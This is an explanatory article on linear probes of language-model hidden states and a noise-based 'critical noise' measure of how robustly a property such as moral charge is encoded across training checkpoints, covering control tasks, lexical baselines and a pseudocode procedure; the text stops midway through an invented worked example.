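# Measuring how fragile a probed property is when noise is added to a language model's activations

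## What a probe is and how noise can test it

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network carries in its internal states. A researcher feeds text to a language model, records the numbers the model computes along the way, and trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the text from those numbers alone. The property might be whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a statement is true, or whether an action is morally charged. If the probe predicts well on text outside its training set, the property is *decodable* from that part of the model.

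Researchers usually judge a probe by its accuracy, the share of test examples it labels correctly. Accuracy is less useful for tracking a model through training, because it often gets close to its maximum early and stays there. A recent remedy is to add random noise to the model's activations and measure how much the probe withstands.

### Hidden states

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Most current models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then computes a new vector for every token, mixing in information from the tokens before it. A token's vector after a given layer is its *hidden state*, or activation, at that layer.

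A model with 16 layers produces 4 × 16 = 64 hidden states for the sentence "She betrayed the woman", if each word counts as one token. The hidden state for "woman" at a late layer can carry information about "betrayed", because each layer up to that point can mix in some of the earlier word. The individual numbers in a hidden state come out of training without anyone assigning them meanings, and most mean little to a person.

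A probe that judges whole sentences needs one vector per sentence, not one per token. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, describes two common ways to get it: averaging the hidden states of all the tokens (mean pooling) or taking only the last token's hidden state. In EleutherAI's comparison, mean pooling did better on one collection of datasets and using the last token did better on another.

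### The linear probe

The word "probe" goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers. Alain and Bengio attached a simple classifier to every layer of a network and compared these classifiers to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. The comparison holds only if the probe never influences the model, so the researcher freezes the model, stores its hidden states, and trains only the probe.

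For a property with two possible labels, a linear probe computes a single number from the hidden state **h**:

score = **w** · **h** + b

Here **w** is a list of weights, one for each entry of **h**, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each entry of **h** by its weight and adding up the results. The probe assigns one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Training adjusts **w** and b so that the score has the correct sign for as many training examples as possible.

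*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives an example in which a probe must distinguish "She betrayed the woman", labelled moral, from "She greeted the woman", labelled neutral. ("Moral" here means morally charged, so it includes wrongdoing.) Suppose each hidden state had only two entries, (3, 1) for the first sentence and (1, 2) for the second, and training had produced the weights (1, −1) and the constant −0.5. The first sentence would score 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the probe would label it moral. The second would score 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.5, so the probe would label it neutral. The points that score exactly zero form a straight line between the two hidden states, called the *decision boundary*. With thousands of entries, the boundary is a flat surface instead of a line, but the score is calculated the same way.

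Two sentences like these, which differ in a word or two and have opposite labels, form a *minimal pair*. Both sentences have the same length, grammar and people, so a probe can't use these to predict the label. It can still use the verb, and a probe that has learned to recognize individual verbs may have little to do with morality. Reblitz-Richardson's dataset contains 240 such pairs, 40 for each of six kinds of moral concern, including care and harm, fairness and cheating, and loyalty and betrayal.

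*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which uses probes to detect errors in a model's reasoning, gives the standard reason for using a linear probe even though a more flexible classifier would often score higher. A non-linear classifier could succeed by learning a complicated boundary that corresponds to no single direction in the hidden states, so its score would partly reflect what the classifier itself had learned to compute. A linear probe can only learn a flat boundary, so its success means that the two classes already lie on opposite sides of one. Alain and Bengio illustrate the point with a photograph of a lion and a printout of raw computer code for the same scene. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help a person who needs to run. Probes similarly measure how easy the information is to use rather than the total amount present.

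### Comparing layers and checkpoints

A single accuracy figure is hard to interpret because it depends on the probe and the test sentences as well as the model, as Belinkov points out in the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021). Comparisons are more useful. A researcher can train one probe per layer on the same sentences to see where in the network a property becomes easy to read. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio's probes mislabelled 99% of images at the raw input and 31% at the last block of layers, and the error rate fell at almost every step in between. Language models need not follow that pattern. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that separates true from false statements with 94% accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, well before the model's last layer.

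Researchers can make the same comparison at different points during training. Some developers publish *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at intervals along the way. Running the same sentences through each checkpoint and training a fresh probe each time shows how probe accuracy changes. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) probed all 32 layers of 360 checkpoints from one model's pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. That comes to 11,520 probes for each property, and the properties included truthfulness, toxicity and privacy. Accuracy rose during the early part of pretraining and only fluctuated after that.

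### Where accuracy stops being informative

A flat curve of this kind may mean either that the model's representation of the property has stopped changing or that it is still changing in ways that don't affect accuracy. Accuracy measures how many examples fall on the correct side of the boundary, but not how far they are from it.

Suppose two layers each have their own probe, and each probe correctly labels 95 of 100 test sentences. In the first layer, every sentence lies 6 units from the probe's decision boundary, while in the second, every sentence lies 0.3 units from it. A small disturbance would leave the first probe's accuracy unchanged but sharply reduce the second's. The layers differ in *margin*, the distance of an example from the decision boundary, which is positive when the probe classifies the example correctly and negative when it does not.

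Reblitz-Richardson observed the ceiling with the moral pairs above. The study used 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers, taken every thousand steps from step 0 to step 36,000. By step 4,000, probe accuracy averaged about 95% across all layers, and it stayed near that level for the rest of the run.

Independent evidence comes from a model trained on program code. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, trained probes to recognise elements of the Python language by their role, for example to tell the word "for" at the head of a loop from the same word inside a comment. Median accuracy was 65% on an untrained copy of the model, 99.8% at the earliest trained checkpoint, and 99.9% about two trillion tokens later. Accuracy had almost no room to rise between those two checkpoints, but the median margin rose from 13.8 to 16.5 and then fell to 14.8. Wilam states these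 margins in each probe's own units, so some of the change may reflect the overall size of the hidden states rather than how well they separate the classes. Still, a flat accuracy curve does not mean that the hidden states have stopped changing.

Probe accuracy does not reach a ceiling early for every property, and for some it never does. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) followed a truth probe through the checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and found that its accuracy rose steadily from step 3,000 to step 80,000. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested 25 models of different sizes on 67 sets of minimal pairs, and the share of sets on which probes succeeded ranged from 13% in the smallest model to 94% in the best one. In cases like these, accuracy still shows differences between checkpoints or models, so a second measure is useful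 mainly where the accuracy curve is high and flat.

### Adding noise until the probe fails

For the second measure, the researcher trains a probe on clean hidden states, then adds a small random number to every entry of each stored hidden state from the test sentences. The researcher runs the same probe on these altered vectors without retraining it, and repeats the test with stronger noise until accuracy falls below a threshold chosen in advance. Reblitz-Richardson set the threshold at 60%, on a task where guessing gives 50%. The smallest noise level that brings accuracy below the threshold is the *critical noise*, σ*.

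Suppose the random numbers added to the two imaginary layers follow a bell curve with a typical size (standard deviation) of 1. In the wide layer, practically no sentence crosses the boundary, and the score stays at 95%. In the narrow layer, about 38% of the sentences cross it, and the score falls to about 61%, not much better than guessing. The narrow layer drops below the 60% threshold when the standard deviation reaches about 1.1, and the wide layer when it reaches about 21. The two layers have the same accuracy without noise, but their critical noise differs by a factor of 20, exactly the ratio of their margins. Real layers are messier because their sentences lie at different distances from the boundary.

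Reblitz-Richardson calls the metric "fragility", but its value is the critical noise, so a high value means that the encoding is robust. A layer with a value of 10 tolerates far more noise than one with a value of 1, which is the more fragile layer. Calling the metric "critical noise" and using "fragile" for low values and "robust" for high values is less likely to cause confusion.

Reblitz-Richardson, of Distiller Labs, proposed this use of noise in June 2026. *Probing with Noise* (Klubička and Kelleher, 2022) had already used noise to erase information from sentence embeddings, which are single vectors that stand for whole sentences. Klubička and Kelleher replaced all the entries of each vector with random ones, kept the vector's overall length, and trained a new probe on the result. For one older type of embedding, the score of a probe for the number of words in the sentence dropped from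 0.95 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. It fell to 0.50 when they also randomised the vector's length, so the length must have carried a little of the information. Their experiment shows where a vector stores information, while critical noise measures how much disturbance the reading of an unchanged probe can take. Other researchers had injected noise into a running network and watched its output, which tests the network as a whole rather than one property within it.

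People who use the method tend to have three questions. One is how firmly a layer encodes the property. Critical noise measures this fairly directly, at least for the particular probe the researcher trained.

Another question is whether the property's resistance to noise changes during training after the probe's accuracy has levelled off. This was the original motivation, but the results need more careful interpretation here because noise of a fixed strength disturbs small activations more than large ones, and the typical size of hidden states differs between layers and shifts during training. The revised version of Reblitz-Richardson's paper attributes most of the change in the raw figures after step 4,000 to this effect of scale.

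A probe's accuracy does not show whether the model itself uses the property when it produces text. Belinkov counts this among the main limitations of all probing, because the researcher trains the probe separately from the model and its accuracy establishes only a correlation. For example, in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes told three kinds of reasoning task apart with 100% accuracy, but the format of the tasks accounted for the whole result, and interventions on the model showed no functional link between the pattern the probes had found and the model's reasoning. Adding noise in the way described here does not show whether the model uses the property either, because the noise goes into stored copies of the hidden states, which only the probe reads.

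## What high probe accuracy does not show

High probe accuracy does not show that a model represents a property robustly or uses it. The probe may be detecting a word that correlates with the property, or fitting the data with its own trainable weights. Even if the model does represent the property, the margins between classes may be so small that slight noise changes the probe's predictions. The model may also represent the property robustly without using it.

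Noise testing addresses only thin margins. Noise pushes a hidden state towards or away from the probe's boundary, whatever that boundary separates. If the probe has learned to detect the word "betrayed", the critical noise measures how firmly the layer encodes that word. A firmly encoded word gives a high critical noise, which is misleadingly reassuring, so researchers have to rule out shortcuts like this before adding noise.

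### How much a linear probe can fit by itself

Whether a linear probe is too simple to learn much on its own depends on how many examples it is trained on. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a follow-up paper that uses the same moral pairs, trains on 32 of every 40 pairs and tests on the other 8. Over all 240 pairs, that makes 384 training sentences and 96 test sentences. The model card for Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B* gives a hidden size of 2,048, so the probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers (one weight per entry plus the constant), more than five times the number of training sentences.

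A researcher could label all 384 training sentences by flipping a coin, and some linear probe would still classify every one correctly, unless the hidden states happened to line up in some special way. Requiring the probe to score exactly +1 on sentences with one label and −1 on the rest gives 384 linear equations in 2,049 unknowns, which have a solution for any choice of labels unless that special alignment occurs. Similarly, in two dimensions, a straight line can separate three points however they are labeled, as long as they don't lie in a row, but no line can separate the four corners of a square if opposite corners share a label. In 2,048 dimensions, the limit is 2,049 points instead of three.

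A probe can fit labels assigned to its training sentences by coin flip, so high training accuracy doesn't show that the activations encode the property. Test accuracy is better evidence, because a probe trained on random labels will get only about half of new sentences right. But if the same word appears in both the training and test sentences, the probe can memorise a label for that word and use it to score well on the test.

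With a small test set, a probe can also score well by chance. Reblitz-Richardson also trained one probe for each of the six kinds of moral concern, which left 16 test sentences per probe, and reported the accuracy at the best of the 16 layers. On the untrained model, these best scores ranged from 62.5% to 75%. Random guessing could produce similar scores. If 16 people each guessed the labels of 16 sentences at random, the best of them would average about 72%. The fair comparison is a little lower, because neighbouring layers resemble each other more than independent guessers do. The first version of the paper ranked the six concerns by how early in training they emerged, but the revised version attributes the apparent order to sampling noise.

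### Random labels as a control

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a remedy for memorised words in 2019, the *control task*. The researcher gives every distinct word a random label, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trains an identical probe on these meaningless labels. A probe that can memorise words will do well on this task too. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) applies the method to current language models and computes, at each layer,

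selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe with 95% accuracy on the real task and 90% on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 95% accuracy is weak evidence that the model's activations encode the property.

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed another remedy in 2020, based on description length. They measured how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In one version, the probe trains on a growing share of the data, and its errors on each new batch add to the code length. A probe that becomes accurate after 20 examples therefore has a shorter code than one that needs 2,000, even if both end at 95% accuracy. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) cites their warning that accuracy can be similar for real and random labels, but reports that control accuracy was clearly lower on its own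 five tasks.

More recent work mostly keeps the random-label control, with some disagreement about when it applies. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, argues that control tasks are irrelevant when there is no mapping from words to labels for a probe to memorise. That seems right, but its further argument that a single linear layer has very little capacity to memorise is less convincing for 384 examples in 2,048 dimensions. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) covers a different set-up, in which researchers compute a direction from one set of prompts and apply it to another. It uses random labels and random directions as controls, and judges each result against the spread of that control, because the two controls differ more in spread than in average.

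*Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether benchmark questions leaked into a model's training data. It has the most useful requirement, which is to include both a random-label control and the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences between the two sets of items.

A control with shuffled labels can detect memorisation, but not a probe's reliance on cues that really do go with the label. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe choosing among ten emotions was right 63.6% of the time. With shuffled training labels it scored 10.6%, close to the 10% expected by chance, so it passed this control. But a classifier given only word counts reached 54.6%, just nine points below the probe on hidden states. The control could not reveal this overlap because shuffling breaks the labels' link to telltale words as well as to the emotions.

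### Vocabulary as a shortcut

The *lexical floor* is the accuracy that a classifier reaches from word counts alone. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) explain why it is needed, using a hypothetical probe that predicts a word's grammatical category with 85% accuracy. Most words belong almost exclusively to one category, so the probe could succeed by recognising the word. The researchers instead predict the hidden states from a list of features, then drop one feature and measure how much worse the prediction gets. In their experiments, grammar contributed something beyond the words, but a high score from an ordinary probe would not have established this.

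Reblitz-Richardson ran the same kind of probe on four sets of minimal pairs across the 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B. The study defines *onset* as the first checkpoint where accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reaches 0.70.

| Dataset | Example of the contrast | Lexical floor | Onset step | Accuracy at onset | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | betrayed / greeted | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.760 | 0.960 |
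| Sentiment | excellent food / terrible food | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.790 | 0.976 |
| Compositional moral | lied to protect / lied to humiliate | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.709 | 0.769 |
| Syntax | the finished report / finished the report | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.717 | 0.774 |

The onset column may not show the order in which the model learns these properties. The probe passes 0.70 first for moral vocabulary, then for sentiment, then for moral judgement in context, and last for grammar, but the datasets rank in exactly the same order by lexical floor. The easier a dataset is for a word counter, the earlier the probe passes 0.70. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and concludes that onset timing alone can't separate an understanding of context from lexical difficulty.

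At onset, the moral-word and sentiment probes were still less accurate than word counts used without a language model. The moral-word probe scored 0.760 at step 1,000, ten points below its word-count baseline, and the sentiment probe was slightly below its own.

The order of the last two rows is also uncertain. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the compositional measurement with four random splits of the data and found onsets at 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000 steps. Two of those are later than the syntax onset of 6,000 steps, which comes from a single split.

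The two moral datasets also test different properties, which makes their onsets hard to compare. The moral-word pairs contrast morally charged sentences with neutral ones, while the compositional pairs contrast right with wrong. The delay from step 1,000 to step 5,000 may come from the harder wording, the change of property, or both.

### Keeping the action the same

Reblitz-Richardson built the compositional dataset to make the vocabulary shortcut much less useful. It has 200 hand-written pairs of sentences that share a main action and differ in a word or two that carry little moral weight alone. For example, "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" becomes wrong when "humiliate" replaces "protect". The sentences differ in motive, in the target of the action, in its consequence, or in the roles of the people involved, with 50 pairs of each type. A list of 47 banned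 words excludes terms such as "murder" and "torture", and the two sentences of a pair must share at least 60% of their content words. Making the contrast depend on context while keeping this overlap took about five rounds of rewriting, because such a contrast tends to need more changed words than the overlap rule allows.

A word-count classifier can still learn that "humiliate" goes with wrongdoing, which is why the floor is 0.63 and not 0.50. The more telling test trains the probe on three constructions and tests it on the fourth, where nearly all the contrasting words are new. On the final OLMo-2 1B model, the probe averaged 0.848 in this test, almost the same as the 0.858 it reached when training and test pairs came from the same constructions. The word-count classifier averaged 0.598. The probe scored at least 0.80 on each of the four held-out constructions. The role pairs (a judge accepts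 a gift to free an innocent prisoner, or a guilty one) have the lowest floor, 0.57, and the probe scored 0.81 on them when they were held out.

This ability appeared early in training. Transfer accuracy was 0.55 on the untrained model, 0.667 at step 2,000 and 0.78 at step 5,000, and it levelled off at about 0.82 around step 9,000. This is strong evidence that the hidden states hold something more general than the identity of particular words.

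The probe may have learned pleasantness rather than morality. "Protect", "safe", "welcome" and "innocent" are more pleasant words than "humiliate", "hurt", "unwelcome" and "guilty", so a probe that learned pleasantness from three constructions could apply it to the fourth. A word counter could not, because it treats "safe" and "protect" as unrelated, while a language model gives related words similar vectors before any layer has combined them. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a probe for the concept of ambition in Llama-3-8B reached 87% using only the average of these raw word vectors. Word counts are therefore too weak a baseline to rule out a pleasantness shortcut.

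The dataset does contain some evidence against the simplest form of this objection. In the target pairs, giving bread to a "hungry" stranger has the moral label and giving it to a "wealthy" one has the immoral label, so the pleasanter word is on the wrong side. A pleasantness probe should get such pairs backwards, yet accuracy on this construction was at least 0.80. This argument assumes that most of the 50 target pairs resemble the published examples, and that the transfer score counts a consistently reversed answer as an error. (The scoring for the lexical floors does not: it takes whichever is higher, the accuracy or one minus the accuracy.)

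It is harder to rule out that a probe is detecting a general sense of good and bad that takes context into account. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied 14 models and located the attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens) that change a model's answer to a moral prompt. The same heads accounted for an equal share of the effect on questions about prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence when the prompt contained the word "morally", and nearly an equal share when it didn't. One direction in the hidden states shifted all these judgements alike, along with judgements of things that were merely good or bad.

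Emotional tone may be part of what the probe detects. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), adding a narrator's positive feelings to a story made models judge the action more acceptable, even though the feelings had no direct bearing on it. Negative feelings had the opposite effect, and adding feelings reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no verdicts. Reblitz-Richardson's follow-up paper finds that probes for the six moral concerns have much more in common than probes for a matched set of non-moral concepts, but lists general emotional salience as an explanation still to be tested. "Evaluation in context" would be a safer name than "moral encoding" for what the transfer test detects.

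### The controls that the study skipped

The appendix to Reblitz-Richardson's paper lists three standard controls for the moral-word probe. The first holds out words, by training the probe without any "betray" pairs and then testing it on them. The second rewords the test sentences to check that the probe still works. The third uses adversarial swaps, which break the link between the label and a surface feature such as sentence length. In the first version of the paper, Reblitz-Richardson estimated that all three would take four to six hours on a laptop and promised the results. The revised version does not include them. In it, Reblitz-Richardson argues that the transfer result makes the held-out words and adversarial swaps unnecessary, and leaves paraphrase to future work.

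This argument is reasonable for the compositional probe. Holding out a construction does not fully hold out its words, because the published examples use "protect" on the moral side in two of the four constructions. But the word counter could use the same overlap and still scored only 0.598.

The argument fails for the moral-word probe, which was trained on other sentences to separate charged from neutral instead of right from wrong. Evidence that one probe does not depend on individual words can't show that another doesn't, especially when the other has a lexical floor of 0.86. This matters for noise testing because the paper's main curve of critical noise over training comes from the moral-word probe. Without the held-out-word test, that curve could reflect how robustly OLMo-2 1B encodes a set of charged verbs.

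### Changing the input on purpose

Another way to expose a shortcut is to change the thing that the property depends on and see whether the probe's output changes with it. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) did this with π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The probe estimated how much of the current task remained, and at layer 0 it accounted for 95% of the variation in the true values (R² = 0.95). The researchers had also tested whether the probe's capacity could explain this accuracy, and at this layer even the larger, non-linear probes did far better on the true labels than on shuffled ones.

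Bhardwaj and colleagues then changed the noun in the instruction, from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate", and kept the images the same. A robot halfway through moving a pear has made no progress on moving an apple, but the layer-0 probe gave almost the same estimates as before. It had probably learned to estimate progress from the images alone. They call a property *weakly decodable* if a probe predicts it on ordinary data, and *strongly decodable* if the same probe also predicts it correctly when the relevant input changes.

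A probe retrained at layer 10, with swapped instructions added to its examples and labelled as no progress, did respond to the noun, but its R² on ordinary data was only 0.33. Part of the drop comes from the layer, where progress is harder to read, and part from the labels, which only roughly approximate true progress. The retrained probe may also have learned to detect a mismatch between the instruction and the scene, which is not quite the same as measuring progress. The robot kept reaching for the original object in all ten trials with a swapped noun, so the probe could read a difference that the robot's actions did not reflect.

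A probe that relies on a shortcut can also score below chance when the shortcut stops matching the property. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe trained on prompts that all followed one rule scored 0.000 at two layers when the rule was reversed, where guessing would give 0.5. Under the original rule, the correct label always matched which of two slots held the larger value, and the probe had learned to compare the slots. When the training prompts included both versions of the rule, comparing the slots no longer predicted the label. Probes at early layers then fell to chance, while one at layer 28 reached 0.984 on new prompt templates.

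Most probes fall between these extremes. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether a probe could identify which capabilities a user's request calls for, and included 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's accuracy fell from 94.0% on ordinary requests to 60.5% on the misleading ones, while the word-count classifier's fell from 83.3% to 38.6%. The probe had therefore relied considerably on wording, but its lead over the word-count classifier grew from 10.7 percentage points on ordinary requests to 21.9 on misleading ones.

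### Checks before adding noise

The cheapest checks come first. They need only the stored hidden states and the sentences.

1. **Split by pair.** Both sentences of a minimal pair belong on the same side of the split. Otherwise a classifier meets near-copies of its training sentences with the opposite label and tends to give the wrong answer, which can push its score below chance and hide a real lexical cue.

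2. **Shuffle the training labels and retrain.** Test accuracy should fall to chance. If it doesn't, look for sentences or source texts that appear on both sides of the split. Where the labels belong to single words, use Hewitt and Liang's version with one random label per word.

3. **Probe an untrained copy of the model.** *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probing and related methods can produce plausible findings even in networks with random weights. Any accuracy above chance here comes from the input, the probe or the choice of the best layer, and not from anything the model has learned.

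4. **Find the strongest surface baseline.** Word counts are a start. Averaged word vectors are usually harder to beat, and *'Layer su Layer'* (2026), a study of an Italian construction, uses vectors of this kind (FastText) as its baseline. It is also worth writing a keyword rule by hand. In *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a probe for styles of moral reasoning scored 0.594 on test questions that the researchers had rewritten to remove telltale wording. That beat the trained word-based classifiers, but simple keyword matching scored 0.750. Reblitz-Richardson requires the compositional probe to beat its lexical floor by at least ten points. By the same standard the moral-word probe would fail at onset and only just pass at step 36,000.

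5. **Hold out words or constructions.** Test on words that never occurred in training, and give the surface baseline the same test, since it may transfer too. This has to be done with the very probe that will receive the noise.

6. **Edit sentences in both directions.** Keep the cue and remove the property, then do the reverse. A probe for moral charge should give a low score to "Her accent betrayed her", which contains the verb but no wrongdoing, and a high score to "She read her sister's diary aloud at dinner", which has the wrongdoing but no charged word.

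## How to run the measurement

To measure critical noise, a researcher needs a model with downloadable weights and a set of labelled sentence pairs. The model processes each sentence once, and all later steps use the stored hidden states, so repeating the test takes little compute.

For a given layer ℓ, let f_ℓ be the trained probe, h_ℓ the hidden states of the test sentences, and A the share of those sentences that the probe labels correctly. Reblitz-Richardson defines the layer's critical noise as

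σ*_ℓ = min{σ ∈ S : A(f_ℓ, h_ℓ + ε) < τ}, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

S is the grid, a short list of noise levels to try, and τ is the accuracy threshold. ε is a list of random numbers, one for each entry of a hidden state, and each sentence gets a new list. N(0, σ²I) means that each number is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the noise is isotropic (equally strong in every direction).

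The first version of the paper used S = {0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10} and τ = 0.6. The revised version extends S up to 100 and averages the accuracy at each noise level over 10 draws.

### The procedure in pseudocode

```
split the pairs into train and test, keeping each pair together
for each checkpoint:
    run the frozen model on every sentence
    store one hidden state per sentence and layer
    for each layer:
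        train a new linear probe on the clean training states
        clean = accuracy of the probe on the clean test states
        if clean < τ:
            record "undefined" and go to the next layer
        for each σ in S, from small to large:
            repeat 10 times:
                add fresh N(0, σ²) noise to every entry of the test states
                score them with the same probe
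            acc[σ] = average of the 10 accuracies
        σ* = smallest σ with acc[σ] < τ
        if there is none, record "> max(S)"
    report clean, acc and σ* for every layer
```

The pseudocode records two cases differently from the published definition. If a layer never falls below τ, the definition gives it the value max(S), which could be mistaken for a real measurement. The definition also gives a value to a layer whose probe had already failed before any noise was added.

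### Splitting the pairs

The split has to keep each pair together, as explained above. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), a study of probes used as safety monitors, removes exact duplicates and then keeps sentences built from the same template on the same side of the split. Reblitz-Richardson also puts the same share of every category in the test set.

The moral-word test set has only 96 sentences. At a clean accuracy of 95%, the standard error is about two percentage points, so small differences between layers are unreliable. The 240 pairs come from a set of 1,200. Using all 1,200 would give 480 test sentences and take about five times the computation, which is usually practical for a model with a billion parameters.

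### Extracting the hidden states

The published code attaches a small function, called a hook, to each layer to copy the layer's output as the model runs. It stores these copies in 16-bit precision but trains the probes in 32-bit, which is a sensible precaution. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports that a common optimiser running in 16-bit precision destroyed all of a language model's weights in a single step, while the loss and gradients still looked normal.

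Layers are easy to misnumber because some tools store the input embeddings (the token vectors before any layer has run) as entry 0, which moves each layer's output up by one entry. In one of Dingeto's tables, the output of layer 20 appears as entry 21 for this reason.

Reblitz-Richardson averages the hidden states of all the tokens in a sentence to get one vector per sentence. Software that processes many sentences together pads the shorter ones with filler tokens, and the average must leave these out. Duan instead uses the hidden state of the last token that isn't padding.

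The argument for using the last token is that it comes after the whole sentence and can carry a summary of it. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) points out that averaging dilutes signals active in only a few tokens. For example, in a minimal pair containing "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today", the first six words are the same in both versions, so their hidden states are identical and only the last five words can help the probe. Averaging divides the contribution of those five words by 11. A pair whose contrasting word comes near the end will therefore tend to have a smaller separation after averaging, and so a lower critical noise, for reasons unrelated to morality.

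The argument for averaging over tokens is that it gives steadier results. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 ways of combining tokens on 17 concepts and three models, using AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The best method, which works with windows of tokens, had a mean AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. Plain averaging varied by less than 0.009 between models, while the last token varied by 0.026. Most of the passages were 300 to 500 tokens long, though, and the last token has much less to summarise in a ten-word sentence. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), averaging raised the AUROC for sentiment by 0.006 to 0.015, but none of these gains was statistically significant.

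These comparisons concern clean accuracy, and the differences are small enough that either choice is defensible. The choice has a much larger effect on σ*, because averaging shrinks independent noise. If a sentence has T tokens and each token's hidden state receives independent noise of standard deviation s, the noise in the average has variance T·s²/T² = s²/T and standard deviation s/√T. Adding noise of strength σ *after* averaging is therefore equivalent to adding independent noise of strength σ√T to every token before averaging.

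For a 16-token sentence, a critical noise of 3 on the averaged vector corresponds to 12 per token. The compositional sentences have 8 to 19 words. If each word is one token, a σ of 1 on the averaged vector corresponds to per-token noise of about 2.8 for the shortest sentences and 4.4 for the longest. A σ* from averaged vectors is therefore not comparable with one from last-token vectors, and comparisons between datasets with different sentence lengths also need care.

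### Training the probes

Reblitz-Richardson trains each probe with Adam, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.01 for 50 epochs (passes through the training set). The training uses no early stopping or weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

These settings affect σ* more than they affect accuracy. Because the probe has far more parameters than training sentences, many different boundaries fit the training data perfectly, and the test sentences lie further from some of these boundaries than from others. The usual training loss has no minimum when a boundary separates the data perfectly, and it keeps falling as the weights grow. Multiplying **w** and b by ten leaves every predicted label unchanged, with or without noise, but the direction of **w** can keep changing as training continues, so stopping at 50 epochs is somewhat arbitrary. A fixed learning rate also acts differently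 on layers with large and small activations.

Dingeto uses ridge regression instead, a linear fit with a fixed penalty on large weights. It has an exact solution, so it needs no random starting weights or stopping point. The penalty has to be set without looking at the test data. Dingeto first chose it by test performance, then repeated the whole analysis with a fixed value and got the same scores to three decimals. Researchers can also keep the random element and measure it, as Duan does by training five probes per layer, each on a different 85% of the training sentences. The researcher should use the same method at every layer and checkpoint.

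### Adding the noise

Noise is added only to the activations of the test sentences. Adding it to the training sentences too would measure how well the property can be read by a probe adapted to noise. Testing on the training sentences would make the layer look too robust, because a probe with this many weights can fit its boundary to those particular sentences.

A single draw of noise gives a rough estimate of accuracy. When the noise is strong enough to bring accuracy down to about 60%, many of the probe's labels depend on chance, and accuracy on 96 sentences has a standard error of about five percentage points. Averaging 10 draws cuts the part due to the noise to about 1.6 points. Averaging doesn't capture variation from the choice of test sentences or the probe's training, because those change only if the researcher repeats the whole procedure with new splits.

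The grid should start low enough that the weakest noise leaves accuracy unchanged, and end high enough that every layer fails. Each level in the published grid is roughly three times the one before, which covers a wide range in a few steps when the researcher doesn't know the right scale. The first version's grid ended too low. At step 4,000 the average critical noise over the 16 layers was exactly 10, the top of the grid, so every layer must have had the maximum value. Some layers could have tolerated far more noise than others, but the difference could not be measured with this grid.

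### Choosing the threshold

On a task with two equally common labels, very strong noise lowers any linear probe's accuracy to about 0.5, the level of guessing, so the accuracy threshold τ has to be above 0.5. If τ is close to the clean accuracy, even a small drop can take the probe below it, including a drop due to chance.

With a fixed threshold, probes that start with higher accuracy have further to fall. By step 36,000, the moral-word probe averaged 96% and the compositional probe 77%, so the compositional probe had less than half as far to fall. A lower σ* for the compositional probe may partly reflect this smaller gap. Reblitz-Richardson cites an earlier method, *Walking Noise* (Borras and colleagues, 2022), that uses a midpoint noise level for each layer. A similar rule for probes would set τ halfway between clean accuracy and chance, so a probe that starts at 95% would have a τ of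 0.725. The threshold would then differ between layers, making a given σ* harder to interpret in terms of accuracy.

If the clean accuracy is already below τ, σ* is meaningless. A probe with 57% clean accuracy will usually stay below 60% at the weakest noise level, so the layer gets a critical noise of 0.1 and looks extremely fragile, even though its probe did not work to begin with. The first version of the paper reported an average critical noise of 0.77 for the untrained model, whose probes averaged 59% accuracy without noise. The rise to 7.81 by step 1,000 therefore shows mainly that the property had become decodable. The revised version warns about this case. To handle a similar problem, Duan sets a minimum clean score (an AUROC of 0.75) before the main experiment and analyses only the probes that reach it.

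### One layer worked through

The numbers below are invented. They describe one layer, with 96 test sentences and accuracies averaged over 10 draws.

| Noise level σ | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.61 |
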